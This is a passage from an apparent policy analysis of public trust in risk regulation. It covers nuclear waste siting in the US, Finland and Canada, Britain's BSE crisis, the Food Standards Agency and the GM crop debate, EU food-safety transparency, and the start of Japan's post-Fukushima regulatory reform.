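In 2002 the Secretary of Energy declared Yucca Mountain suitable. Nevada's governor vetoed the site, and Congress overrode the veto. When the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, the Senate majority leader was Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had fought the project for years. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application and dismantled the office responsible for the repository.

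In 2013, a court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities, to resume its review of the Yucca Mountain repository. By 2015, the commission's staff had concluded that the repository could reasonably be expected to protect public health for a million years, but the Department of Energy still lacked the land and water rights it needed. About 300 formal objections still awaited a hearing, which Congress did not fund. Patteson (2026) reports in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* that the site is unfinished and abandoned nearly 40 years after Congress chose it.

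Supporters of the project say that one powerful senator, Harry Reid, killed a sound repository, and the hearing memo also attributes the withdrawal to policy rather than technical reasons. Reid's position clearly mattered, and a state without such an ally might have lost. But a government that imposes a site has to keep overcoming opposition for the decades it takes to study, license and build a repository, and Nevada needed to win only once in that time.

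### What the Blue Ribbon Commission recommended

After abandoning Yucca Mountain, the administration appointed the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, which reported in January 2012. The commission warned that forcing a site on an unwilling state or community would probably be slow, expensive and unsuccessful. It did not evaluate Yucca Mountain or propose another site.

It recommended consent-based siting instead. It let each host decide how to give consent, but suggested that a good test was whether the state and the affected tribes and local governments would sign legally binding agreements with the operator. It also wanted Congress to charter a new organisation solely to manage waste, and to give it dependable access to the fees electricity customers were paying.

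The department accepted the principle of consent fairly quickly, in January 2013, and published a draft process on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office. A campaigner told Public News Service (2023) that the process then lapsed until the Biden administration revived it. Under Biden, the department paid outside groups to discuss the subject locally. One, a regional body in Colorado, received tens of thousands of dollars to sound out city and county officials (KUNC, *Many states have resisted nuclear waste storage plans*, 2025). KUNC's *Mistrust bubbles up as nuclear waste storage talks come to rural Colorado* (2025) reports that some residents were suspicious of the talks, including people who already lived near contaminated land.

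Congress never created the new organisation, so the Department of Energy still runs the programme. In November 2013 a court ruled that the government could not keep collecting the fee, about $750 million a year, while it had no plan for the waste. The fund held $51 billion in September 2025, but the department cannot spend it unless Congress votes to release it. Taxpayers have paid power companies $12.2 billion in damages for the missed 1998 deadline, and the department estimates that it could owe up to $44 billion more.

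### Finland and Canada

Finland began its search for a site in 1983, a year after the American Act. Its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the host municipality a veto that neither the government nor parliament could override. Posiva, a company owned by the country's nuclear power producers, studied the bedrock at four sites and applied in 1999 to build at one, Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The national regulator, STUK, gave a favourable preliminary view of the safety case in January 2000. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour later that month, and parliament approved the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

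Canada found a site with local consent after an earlier failure. In 1998 a federal panel found deep disposal technically sound as a concept but lacking broad public support. A 2002 law required the power companies to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which promised to build only where it had an informed and willing host. It invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 did. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had each agreed to go ahead. The hosts' veto rests on the organisation's promise, not on law as Eurajoki's did.

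| | Yucca Mountain | Finland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could refuse** | Nevada, unless Congress overrode it | Eurajoki's council, finally | The township and the First Nation |
| **What hosts were offered** | Annual payments for giving up the veto | Mainly property tax and jobs | Negotiated payments, about C$170 million for Ignace |
| **Who checks the science** | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | STUK | The federal nuclear regulator and impact assessors, and the First Nation's own review |
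| **From search to political choice of site** | 1982 to 2002 | 1983 to 2001 | 2010 to 2024 |
| **Progress** | Abandoned without a licence decision | Operating licence sought in 2021, trial runs without spent fuel from 2024 | Still needs approvals, opening planned for the 2040s |

Asking for consent took no longer than proceeding without it. There were still delays, and the review of the operating licence by STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, ran well past its original date. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the United States as scrambling to catch up with Finland. It also reports a common view among experts and community leaders that the hard part is now social, because engineers know how to build a repository.

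The Finnish and Canadian cases do not show that any community will agree if asked. Eurajoki had lived with reactors since the 1970s and drew much of its income from them, so its vote may partly reflect the dependence that Lehtonen and his colleagues warn about. Seeking a willing host also requires someone to decide who counts as a host. In Canada, the site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace, and Eagle Lake First Nation, which says that the land is in its territory, went to court because the organisation had not treated it as a host.

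### The American campuses of 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration invited states to bid for what it calls Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. A campus would make and enrich fuel, reprocess spent fuel and deal with the waste, and might also have reactors and data centres. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026), 26 states applied. The department, which is promoting the scheme, gave upper estimates for a campus of $50 billion in investment, $10 billion in state and local tax, and nearly 25,000 jobs.

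On 28 July the department named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as potential hosts. West Virginia joined them in September and left the same month. On 1 December the department moved Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma on to drafting host agreements (Patel, 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). Idaho is still negotiating (Mullenix, 2026, *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus*).

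It is unclear what the five states have agreed to. The Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026) says they agreed to accept waste from around the country in exchange for federal help. But the law firm Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) notes that the July memorandums are not binding. The department uses the word "disposition" for what would happen to the waste, but Portuondo (2026), in *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*, found that it had given few details of what this means. The department's public material stresses recycling, while a leaked White House document treats the campuses as possible permanent disposal sites.

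The states have different plans for the leftover waste. Camacho and Northey (2026), in *Nuclear waste delivers a political haymaker*, report that Tennessee proposes a mined repository, Louisiana is considering salt domes under the Gulf of Mexico, and Oklahoma wants to lower canisters into deep boreholes. A 2020 paper co-written by Allison Macfarlane, a geologist and former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found Oklahoma's Anadarko Basin poorly suited to boreholes because of its shale gas and earthquake risk. The company that would drill them says the paper overstates the difficulties. The American states have volunteered before most of the site work has been done, whereas Posiva had studied the rock for years before Eurajoki voted.

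### Who has consented?

The campus programme meets part of the commission's test. No state has to take part, and West Virginia left without penalty. A signed host agreement could also be the kind of binding contract the commission had in mind. The department's spokesman said the programme had succeeded because it let "states and local communities decide for themselves".

The West Virginia governor's energy office offered four sites for nuclear waste without consulting residents or local officials, according to a *Washington Post* article that nuclear-news reprinted as *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026). One was a flooded limestone quarry near Harpers Ferry, on a Civil War battlefield. The president of the county commission thought it was a joke. The state's 48-page pitch began with recycling and temporary storage of spent fuel, as McElhinny (2026)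 reports in *Administration*, and it called community support "foundational". A newspaper obtained the document through a public records request. Governor Patrick Morrisey called the story "fake news" and within days withdrew the state from consideration, saying it would not be a dumping ground for waste.

Secrecy extended beyond West Virginia. Axios' *Four states volunteer to host nuclear complexes including waste* (2026) reported that in April the department would not name the states that had responded, although some governors had announced their own bids. Focal News' *Oklahoma Moves Closer to Hosting $50 Billion Nuclear Campus* (2026) reported that Oklahoma is negotiating its agreement before anyone has chosen a site within the state. Several communities there want the campus, and lawmakers are asking for guarantees on safety and transparency. But until the state picks a site, the people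 who would live beside the waste cannot consent or refuse.

Levels of government also disagree over who has the right to approve a site, as they have in New Mexico and Utah. New Mexico already has a deep repository for waste from weapons production. According to a news report reprinted by the Energy Communities Alliance, the state wants the power to stop shipments, while leaders in the nearby town of Carlsbad want more nuclear facilities. Utah's proposed campus would be in Tooele County, where the Skull Valley Band of Goshute once agreed to host a private storage site for spent fuel. Utah's leaders fought that plan for years and helped to stop it in 2006.

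By the commission's standard, the three remaining states have agreed to negotiate but have not yet consented to a repository. Utah's legislature has yet to consider a bill that could allow long-term storage and disposal at the campus, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. Congress would also have to act, because the 1987 amendment still names Yucca Mountain as the only repository site. A governor who signs in 2027 would be relying on a future Congress, which Sullivan declined to do.

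The timetable is another reason for doubt. The department originally expected the first facilities to be running in 2027, but the December announcement gave no dates. Matt Bowen, who studies nuclear policy at Columbia University, told the *Washington Post* that he doubted the states would move as fast as the administration wanted.

### Can benefits replace trust?

The campus programme tests whether a distrusted department can get agreement by offering enough in return. The National Academies cite experience from environmental disputes suggesting that people may suspend their distrust in exchange for more power over decisions, more information, more control and compensation for the burden. Tuler and Kasperson similarly argue that institutions can be designed to work despite distrust. But money is only one item on the National Academies' list, and the programme has been much more specific about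 money than about power or information.

Lake Barrett, a former official of the department, thinks it is wise to offer nuclear waste together with facilities that people want, and says voters fear the waste less than they did 30 years ago. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that American support for nuclear power rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. This helps explain why politicians now compete for waste sites that their predecessors fought. But people can approve of nuclear power without trusting whoever buries the waste, and the West Virginia bid collapsed within days of becoming public, despite the promised jobs. A package of benefits seems able to persuade a governor to negotiate, but keeping a county's support through decades of construction is harder.

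Critics often object that such payments are bribes. Tuler and Kasperson warn that compensation can look like a bribe and can divide a community into winners and losers. It can even reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a repository for less radioactive waste. About 51% said yes, but the figure fell to about 25% when the interviewers added that residents would receive compensation. The offer may have made residents see acceptance as a sale rather than a civic duty, or led them to believe the risk was worse than they had thought.

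The usual argument for paying a host is that it carries a burden for the whole country, so paying it nothing would be unfair. That seems right, provided that the host has a real power to refuse and the payment does not influence the judgement of safety. The offer to Nevada did not meet the first condition, because the state had to give up its veto to get the money. Ignace and Eurajoki could accept the project with its benefits or turn it down.

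Another objection is that people alive today cannot consent for those who will live beside the waste in 500 years. Nobody can fully answer this. But leaving the fuel in casks on the surface would also commit later generations to guarding and repackaging it. About a quarter of the American storage sites no longer have a working reactor, and their neighbours agreed to a power station, not to indefinite waste storage. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, proposed postponing the repository and keeping waste in dry casks at the power stations, to allow time to resolve the political dispute. The United States did roughly that by default, but made little use of the time to resolve the dispute. Building in stages and keeping the waste retrievable would leave later generations some choice, though Tuler and Kasperson note that reversing course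 can make managers look incompetent.

The hardest objection to a local veto is that it lets a few thousand people block something the whole country needs. Switzerland came to accept this argument after voters in Wolfenschiessen's canton rejected the repository in 1995 and again in 2002. A new law then replaced the cantons' veto with the option of a national referendum. The Swiss waste organisation chose a different site in 2022 but has not yet built there, so it is too early to say whether the change worked.

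The United States overrode a veto of a proposed waste repository, but the repository was never built. A government that honours a refusal may find the next community more willing to listen. Tuler and Kasperson suggest that even a failed search can build trust if it was open and voluntary. But they admit that requiring consent can cause delay, and if every community refuses, the country still has to keep the waste somewhere.

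## Britain after mad cow disease: a new food regulator and a debate on GM crops

The United States could leave its spent fuel in casks while politicians argued about where to bury it. A government that suspects a hazard in food has less time, because people need to know what they can safely eat today. From 1986 the British government faced such a hazard in beef. For years it told the public that beef was safe, but in 1996 it had to announce that people had probably caught a fatal disease from cattle.

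### How reassurance failed

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. Government vets identified it in November 1986. It spread because manufacturers put protein from cattle carcasses, some of them infected, into cattle feed. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is always fatal and has killed 178 people in Britain, many of them young.

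Officials saw early on that people might be at risk. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes a senior official at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, who told colleagues in early 1988 that "we do not know" whether BSE could pass to humans. That summer the government banned the feed. It also asked a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger. In February 1989 the working party judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, largely because scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, did not seem to have done so. It added that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. Later that year, as a precaution, the government banned from human food the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord.

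In public, ministers and officials repeated the reassuring part of this advice and mostly left out the warning. In May 1990 a pet cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could cross between species. The chief medical officer responded that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new form of CJD. Within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef.

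### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A new government set up a public inquiry in January 1998 under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. The inquiry had to decide whether the official response up to 20 March 1996 had been adequate, given what people knew at the time (BSE Inquiry, 2000).

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) criticised officials less than many people had expected. It found that most of those responsible "emerge with credit" and that the government had taken sensible measures, though sometimes late and without enough care over enforcement. The government had not lied, because it believed the risk to humans was remote. But it was so anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction that it ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. When the public learned that the risk was real, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what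 the government said about risk in general.

Although the government did not hide the accumulating evidence that BSE was unlike scrapie, it failed to tell people that this evidence had changed the likelihood of human infection. The claim that beef was safe also depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous parts of each animal, and the BSE Inquiry found that some official statements did not mention this condition. Even where these statements were literally defensible, they misled listeners into believing that humans could not catch BSE.

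Reassurance may also have made beef less safe by weakening the precautions meant to keep the risk small. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not told the people who carried out and enforced those precautions that humans might be at risk. A slaughterhouse worker who keeps hearing that beef is safe has little reason to take care to remove every piece of spinal cord. Officials often overlook this effect when they assume that calming the public does no harm if the risk turns out to be small.

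According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the BSE Inquiry described the official approach as "sedation", and officials' aims included protecting beef exports as well as avoiding panic. The aim of protecting exports raised the question of whose interests the agriculture ministry had served, since it was responsible for both farmers' prosperity and food safety. The inquiry concluded that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. An editorial in The Independent said Lord Phillips had been generous, and argued that his own evidence strengthened the case for abolishing the ministry.

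The inquiry had studied the documents and heard the witnesses, so its view of what officials intended deserves more weight than a newspaper's. But shoppers could not see those intentions, so they could not tell whether a ministry with two sets of clients was putting them first. That uncertainty is a reason to separate the two jobs, even if every official had behaved well.

The ethical analysis *BSE in the UK* criticises how the government communicated the Southwood working party's report. It argues that official statements did not address the uncertainty at all, apparently because officials feared that the public would overreact. Farmers Weekly's *BSE report sparks openness pledge* reported that the government's first response to the inquiry accepted that openness would build trust only if the government was fully prepared to acknowledge uncertainty. Researchers have since tested whether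 people do overreact when officials admit a risk, in experiments about vaccines and mobile phones.

### The Lords on science and society

While Phillips was still at work, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, examined the wider problem of public trust in science. Its report, *Science and Society*, came out in early 2000. Lord Jenkin of Roding, who led the inquiry, summarised it for the House a year later, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 16 February 2001 vol 622 cc405-59* (2001). The committee had found, paradoxically, that the British public had a large appetite for popular science and recognised the benefits of technology, yet many people were sceptical of what scientists told them. It called this "a crisis of trust".

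Part of its explanation was that experts tend to treat a dispute as purely scientific when it also involves values. People then object to having their other concerns ruled out, and the experts mistake this for hostility to science. For example, a shopper may dislike GM soya because she does not want a few companies to control the seed supply, and a study showing that the soya is not toxic does not address that concern.

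The committee wanted scientists and officials to listen to the public as well as inform it. It also wanted regulators to be open by default and to meet in public, as American regulators did. It rejected special rules for science reporting, which a House of Commons committee had proposed, and told scientists to accept bad coverage along with good.

The government accepted almost all of the 26 detailed recommendations but refused to create a separate stream of university funding to reward researchers for communicating with the public. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, used a £1 million gift to start a programme of dialogue. Even some supporters of the report still held views close to the one-way view of communication that it had set out to replace. Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, said in the same debate that people's objections to science often shrink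 once someone explains the issues clearly.

Twenty years later, UKRI's *Science and society, 20 years on* described the report as "widely credited" with a shift towards public engagement. UKRI, the main government funder of British research, has its own engagement programmes to defend. Experts quoted in Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report* (2020) complained that institutions were still ignoring the recommendations. Winston said that people still did not trust scientists, but polling by Ipsos does not support this. The share of Britons who trusted scientists to tell the truth rose from 63% in 1997 to more than 80% by 2018, though nobody has shown that the Lords report caused the rise.

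### The Food Standards Agency

The main institutional remedy for BSE was a new regulator, the Food Standards Agency. It opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips Inquiry reported, although people often describe it as a response to that inquiry. Philip James, a nutrition scientist, had drawn up the plan for the agency in 1997 at the request of Tony Blair, who became prime minister that May.

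The government dealt with the ministry's divided loyalties by moving food safety to the new agency. The Food Standards Act 1999 gave the agency the main aim of protecting public health and consumers' other interests in food, with no duty to promote farming. The agency is a government department without a minister at its head, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers. After the Fukushima accident, Japan similarly separated nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power.

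The other parts of the design dealt with secrecy. An appointed board runs the agency, and discusses and decides policy at meetings that anyone can watch. The Act lets the agency publish its advice to ministers, who can still reject it but would usually have to do so publicly. After the Phillips report, the agency promised in a statement carried by Just Food never again to withhold vital information about food risks, adding that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so".

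The agency soon had to show that it meant this. Scientists feared that sheep, which had eaten some of the same feed as cattle, might have BSE that was being mistaken for scrapie. The agency told the public about the possibility but did not advise people to stop eating lamb. *BSE in the UK* used this case to assess the agency and found it committed to openness and to discussing uncertainty, but judged that it had not fully achieved transparency. The paper defined transparency as stating clearly the facts and value judgements behind advice, and how the advice follows from them. This standard is demanding, but a shopper who hears that a risk is possible cannot judge the advice unless she also knows how much risk the agency was willing to accept on her behalf.

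The agency has measured public opinion of itself since its first year, but it has changed the questions several times:

| When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | People told about the new agency | 52% viewed it positively |
| Published February 2002 | The 71% who had heard of it | About 80% trusted it |
| September 2008 | People who had heard of it | 50% rated it as an organisation they could trust |
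| March 2010 | People who had heard of it | 50% on the same question |
| October 2022 to January 2023 | People who knew something about it | 78% trusted it to do its job |
| April to July 2024 | The same | 69% |
| May to August 2025 | The same | 79% |

The first figure comes from a survey summary in Just Food, and the second from a health minister's written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 July 2002 vol 389 cc1099-100W* (2002). The apparent fall from 80% to 50% is probably not real. The agency had moved the question to a different survey and asked people to rate the agency on a seven-point scale from "an organisation I don't trust" to "an organisation I can trust". In the agency report *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, Atkinson (2010) warned that results from the two surveys were not comparable. Trust on the new question fell to 44% in December 2009 and was back at 50% three months later.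 The agency thought the wording, order and scale of the questions had probably caused the swing, and commissioned a review of the survey.

The recent figures come from a single series and are more reliable, with some limits. In 2025, 5,898 adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland responded to the Food Standards Agency's survey, a response rate of about 25%. The agency asked the trust question only of the 58% of respondents who knew at least a little about its work. The figures therefore exclude people who have never heard of the agency, though they may still depend on it.

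None of the surveys shows that the agency's design created the trust. Nobody had asked the same question about the agriculture ministry, so there is no baseline. Just Food reported that the share of people concerned about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002, but the epidemic was also ending. The number of cattle cases reported by farmers fell from more than 37,000 in 1992 to fewer than 1,500 in 2000, mainly because of feed bans that came before the agency.

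People's opinion of the agency also moves with their opinion of other things. Confidence in the food supply chain as a whole fell from 76% in the winter of 2022–23 to 68% in mid-2023, when food prices were rising fast, and was back at 77% by the winter of 2024–25. The Food Standards Agency's *F&Y2 Wave 10* cautions that the cost of living, a change of government and lower trust in government may have affected people's answers. It would be a mistake to treat the fall in trust in the agency in 2024, or the recovery in 2025, as a judgment of its conduct.

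The surveys do show that most people who know the agency trust it, a quarter of a century after a food scandal that could have discredited any official body in the field. The agency has kept that trust although ministers have changed its job. Its independence in law did not stop a new government in 2010 from moving nutrition policy in England to the health department, and much of food labelling to the department that had replaced the agriculture ministry. After shops were found selling horsemeat as beef in 2013, the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported that the split had caused confusion about who was responsible.

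### GM crops and the farm trials

The new agency inherited a dispute over genetically modified (GM) food, made from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered. In February 1996, a month before Dorrell's announcement, two British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and they sold well. Later that year American exporters began shipping GM and ordinary soya beans mixed together. Soya went into a large share of processed food, and shoppers could not tell which products contained the GM kind. By the end of 1999 the main supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands.

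The contrast suggests that people objected to losing the choice as much as to the technology. But the BSE announcement came between the two products, and in 1998 scientists began arguing publicly over whether GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. The tomato purée might also have failed if it had been launched in 1999.

The government and the biotechnology industry agreed that nobody would grow GM crops commercially until researchers had tested their effects on wildlife. The tests, called the farm-scale evaluations, covered maize, beet and oilseed rape modified to survive a powerful weedkiller. For each crop, the researchers split about 60 or more fields in two, with the GM variety on one half and a conventional variety on the other. Farmers managed each half as they would in practice, and the researchers counted the weeds, seeds and insects on both.

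The researchers published the results for the spring-sown crops in October 2003. The GM halves of the beet and rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects such as butterflies, than the conventional halves. The opposite was true for maize. The researchers attributed the differences to the weedkillers, not to the altered genes. Farmers had treated most of the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that the GM maize's advantage for wildlife would shrink without atrazine but would not disappear.

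These large, careful experiments dealt with only one of the public's questions. They could not show whether GM food was safe to eat or whether farmers would come to depend on a few seed companies. Some opponents also thought that planting the crops outdoors, even for a trial, was itself the step that needed permission. Activists pulled up crops in several of the fields. In September 2000 a jury in Norwich acquitted the director of Greenpeace UK, Lord Melchett, and 27 others of criminal damage to a trial crop.

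In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body, told the government that the trials alone could not settle the matter. It recommended a national debate, and in 2002 ministers agreed to hold one.

### "GM Nation?"

The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. An independent board organised it, with members from both sides of the argument. Malcolm Grant, the chair of the commission, led the board. The government first offered £250,000 and later doubled this.

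The board held six large regional meetings and supported several hundred smaller ones organised by councils, churches and local groups. People could also fill in a questionnaire at a meeting or online, and about 37,000 did. The board knew that this process would attract people with strong opinions, so it recruited 77 members of the public who had not been involved in the issue for separate discussion groups. These groups met once, spent two weeks learning about GM and then met again.

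More than half of the people who filled in the questionnaire said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and only 2% would accept them whatever the circumstances. About 86% said they would be unhappy to eat GM food. Many said they did not trust the government or the biotechnology companies, and suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. The board concluded that there was little support for growing the crops soon. The 77 recruits began with less settled views and were more willing to see benefits, for example in medicine or for poor countries. But the board reported that their doubts about the risks grew as they learned more, whereas Winston had expected explanation to reduce such doubts. This finding rests on a small number of people.

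A team of social scientists led by Tom Horlick-Jones of Cardiff University evaluated the debate independently. They watched the meetings, surveyed participants and published *A Deliberative Future?* in 2004. They thought the debate was an important experiment and that the board had tried hard to be fair, but they also found serious faults. The board had too little time and money, and the open meetings drew mostly people who were already engaged with the issue, many of them highly educated. Participants often enjoyed the discussion but doubted the government would take any notice of it.

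Just after the debate ended, the evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people across Britain to find out how far participants differed from the rest of the public. Of those surveyed, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Most had not heard of the debate. The evaluators concluded that the board had probably overstated outright opposition, although opponents in the survey still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one.

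A citizens' jury that the Food Standards Agency ran in Slough that spring reached a different conclusion. After hearing witnesses, the 15 jurors decided by nine votes to six that GM food should be available to buy in Britain. Fifteen people in one town cannot represent a country either, and the jury considered whether shops should sell GM food, while "GM Nation?" was mostly about whether farmers should grow GM crops. The agency had been set up to be free of farming interests, but it could still lose trust by seeming to take a side. Critics took the jury as a sign that it favoured GM, and in 2005 a review of the agency by Baroness Dean, a Labour peer, found that many of the people she consulted thought it had leaned towards GM food and against organic food.

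On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decision. She said that there was no scientific case for a blanket ban and that ministers would judge each crop separately. Britain would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape because of the trial results, but would allow one variety of GM maize if farmers grew it as they had in the trials. The government also said that farmers who lost money because GM crops had contaminated theirs should be compensated, but not by taxpayers or non-GM farmers. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it, saying that the conditions and delays had made it uneconomic. No one has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since.

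The decision followed the trials much more closely than the debate. Before the debate began, ministers already favoured judging each crop separately. Afterwards they approved the only crop that had done well in the field trials, although most participants in the debate wanted none approved. The debate may have influenced the conditions of approval, which reflected participants' worries about contamination and who would pay for it. Opponents got the result they wanted because a company gave up, so the result gave them no reason to think that the government had listened.

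### Can a late debate build trust?

No survey compared the same people's trust in the government on GM crops before and after the debate, so the debate's effect on trust is unknown. *Eurobarometer* found that British trust in those managing the risks of biotechnology recovered between 1999 and 2002, before "GM Nation?" started.

There are good reasons to doubt that the debate helped much. By 2003 the companies had already developed the crops, the trials were finished and campaigners on both sides had argued in public for years. Participants also lacked the two most useful sources of evidence about the crops. The government had commissioned a review of the science to inform the debate, but the scientists published it on 21 July, three days after the debate closed, and the trial results came out in October.

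Ministers also had less legal choice than the debate implied. The EU authorised GM crops for all its members, and a country that wanted to keep one out needed evidence of a risk to health or the environment. Ministers could not refuse a crop because they or the public disliked corporate control of seeds. Inviting the public to discuss a question the law has already settled is likely to reduce trust when people find out. American waste officials similarly tended to consult the public on how to run a facility after deciding to build it.

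These problems led some researchers to argue for public debate much earlier, before companies have invested heavily and campaigners have taken sides. Britain had tried this in November 1994, when the Science Museum in London brought together 16 members of the public to question experts on plant biotechnology and write a report. The panel gave the technology qualified support and asked for clear labelling. But no one in government had undertaken to act on the report, and the unlabelled soya arrived two years later. An early debate can be as ineffective as a late one, and few people will give up their evenings to discuss a technology that does not yet affect them.

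When a debate is held therefore seems to matter less than whether it can still change decisions. "GM Nation?" might have done more for trust if ministers had said beforehand which decisions were open, such as the rules on labelling, separation distances and compensation, and which EU law had settled. It would probably still not have satisfied people who opposed all GM crops.

### Opening up food safety science in the EU

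Since 2015 the EU has let national governments ban the growing of a GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy or town planning, and more than half of the member states soon did so. In making this change, the EU conceded the point the Lords had made about values, because a government no longer had to present a political objection as a scientific one.

BSE also changed how the EU assessed food risks. In 2002 the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority to give scientific advice separately from the politicians who act on it. The authority relies heavily on companies' studies of their own products, because EU law makes applicants pay to prove that their products are safe. In 2017 more than a million people signed a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate, which also demanded that regulators rely only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. In 2019 the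 EU's General Court ruled that the authority had been wrong to withhold parts of the industry's glyphosate studies.

The EU responded with a law on the transparency of food risk assessment, which has applied since March 2021. The European Food Safety Authority now automatically publishes the studies in an application at an early stage, removing only details that meet a narrow test of confidentiality. It then asks the public whether other relevant data exist. Companies and laboratories must also register each study before it begins. If a company registers a study and then leaves it out of its application without a good reason, the authority can refuse to proceed. This makes it much harder to run several tests and submit only the favourable one. In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the European Commission can order its own study to check the evidence.

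The law did not grant the petition's main demand, since companies still commission and pay for most of the studies, but it makes those studies easier to check. Few shoppers will read a toxicology file, so any gain in trust probably depends on independent scientists and campaign groups reading the files and telling the public what they find. If they find serious errors, trust may deservedly fall.

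Gene editing has since reopened the argument about GM crops. It can change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding any from another species, and the result may be indistinguishable from a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants still fall under the GM rules. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025.

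Under the agreement, gene-edited plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be exempt from the GM rules on risk assessment and labelling, once an authority confirmed that they qualified. Plants with more complex changes would stay under the GM rules, as would any edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide. The new rules will apply only two years after they enter into force, so gene-edited crops in the EU have remained under the full GM law throughout 2026.

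Labelling was one of the most disputed points. In 2024 the European Parliament had voted to label all food from gene-edited plants, but under the agreement only the seeds of the lightly edited group would carry a label. Farmers could then choose whether to grow these plants, but shoppers could avoid them only by buying organic food, which is not allowed to contain gene-edited plants. Supporters say it makes no sense to label a plant that could have come from ordinary breeding, and that a label would look like a warning about a risk for which there is no evidence. England does not require a label on such food either. Since November 2025 companies there have been able to apply to sell "precision bred" food without one, although the Food Standards Agency's own research had found that most consumers wanted it labelled. The agency instead keeps a public register of the products, which shoppers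 would have to look up.

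## Japan's new nuclear regulator after Fukushima

In 2012 Japan took nuclear safety away from a ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as Britain had taken food safety away from a ministry that also served farmers. The American task force of 1993 had found no persuasive evidence that reorganising an agency restores trust by itself, but Japan also rewrote its safety rules and applied them to every existing reactor.

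Japan created its new nuclear regulator after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply. The working reactors shut down and emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

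### The finding of regulatory capture

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed its own ten-member commission to investigate the accident. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor, led it, and the members included a seismologist, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed displaced residents and plant workers. In July 2012 it concluded that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO".

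The main regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the industry ministry. The ministry's job was to expand nuclear power, and its officials moved in and out of NISA during their careers. The commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture.

The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* states that NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but NISA gave the company no specific instructions. Regulators also told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain evidence of such dealings because NISA had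 not answered several requests.

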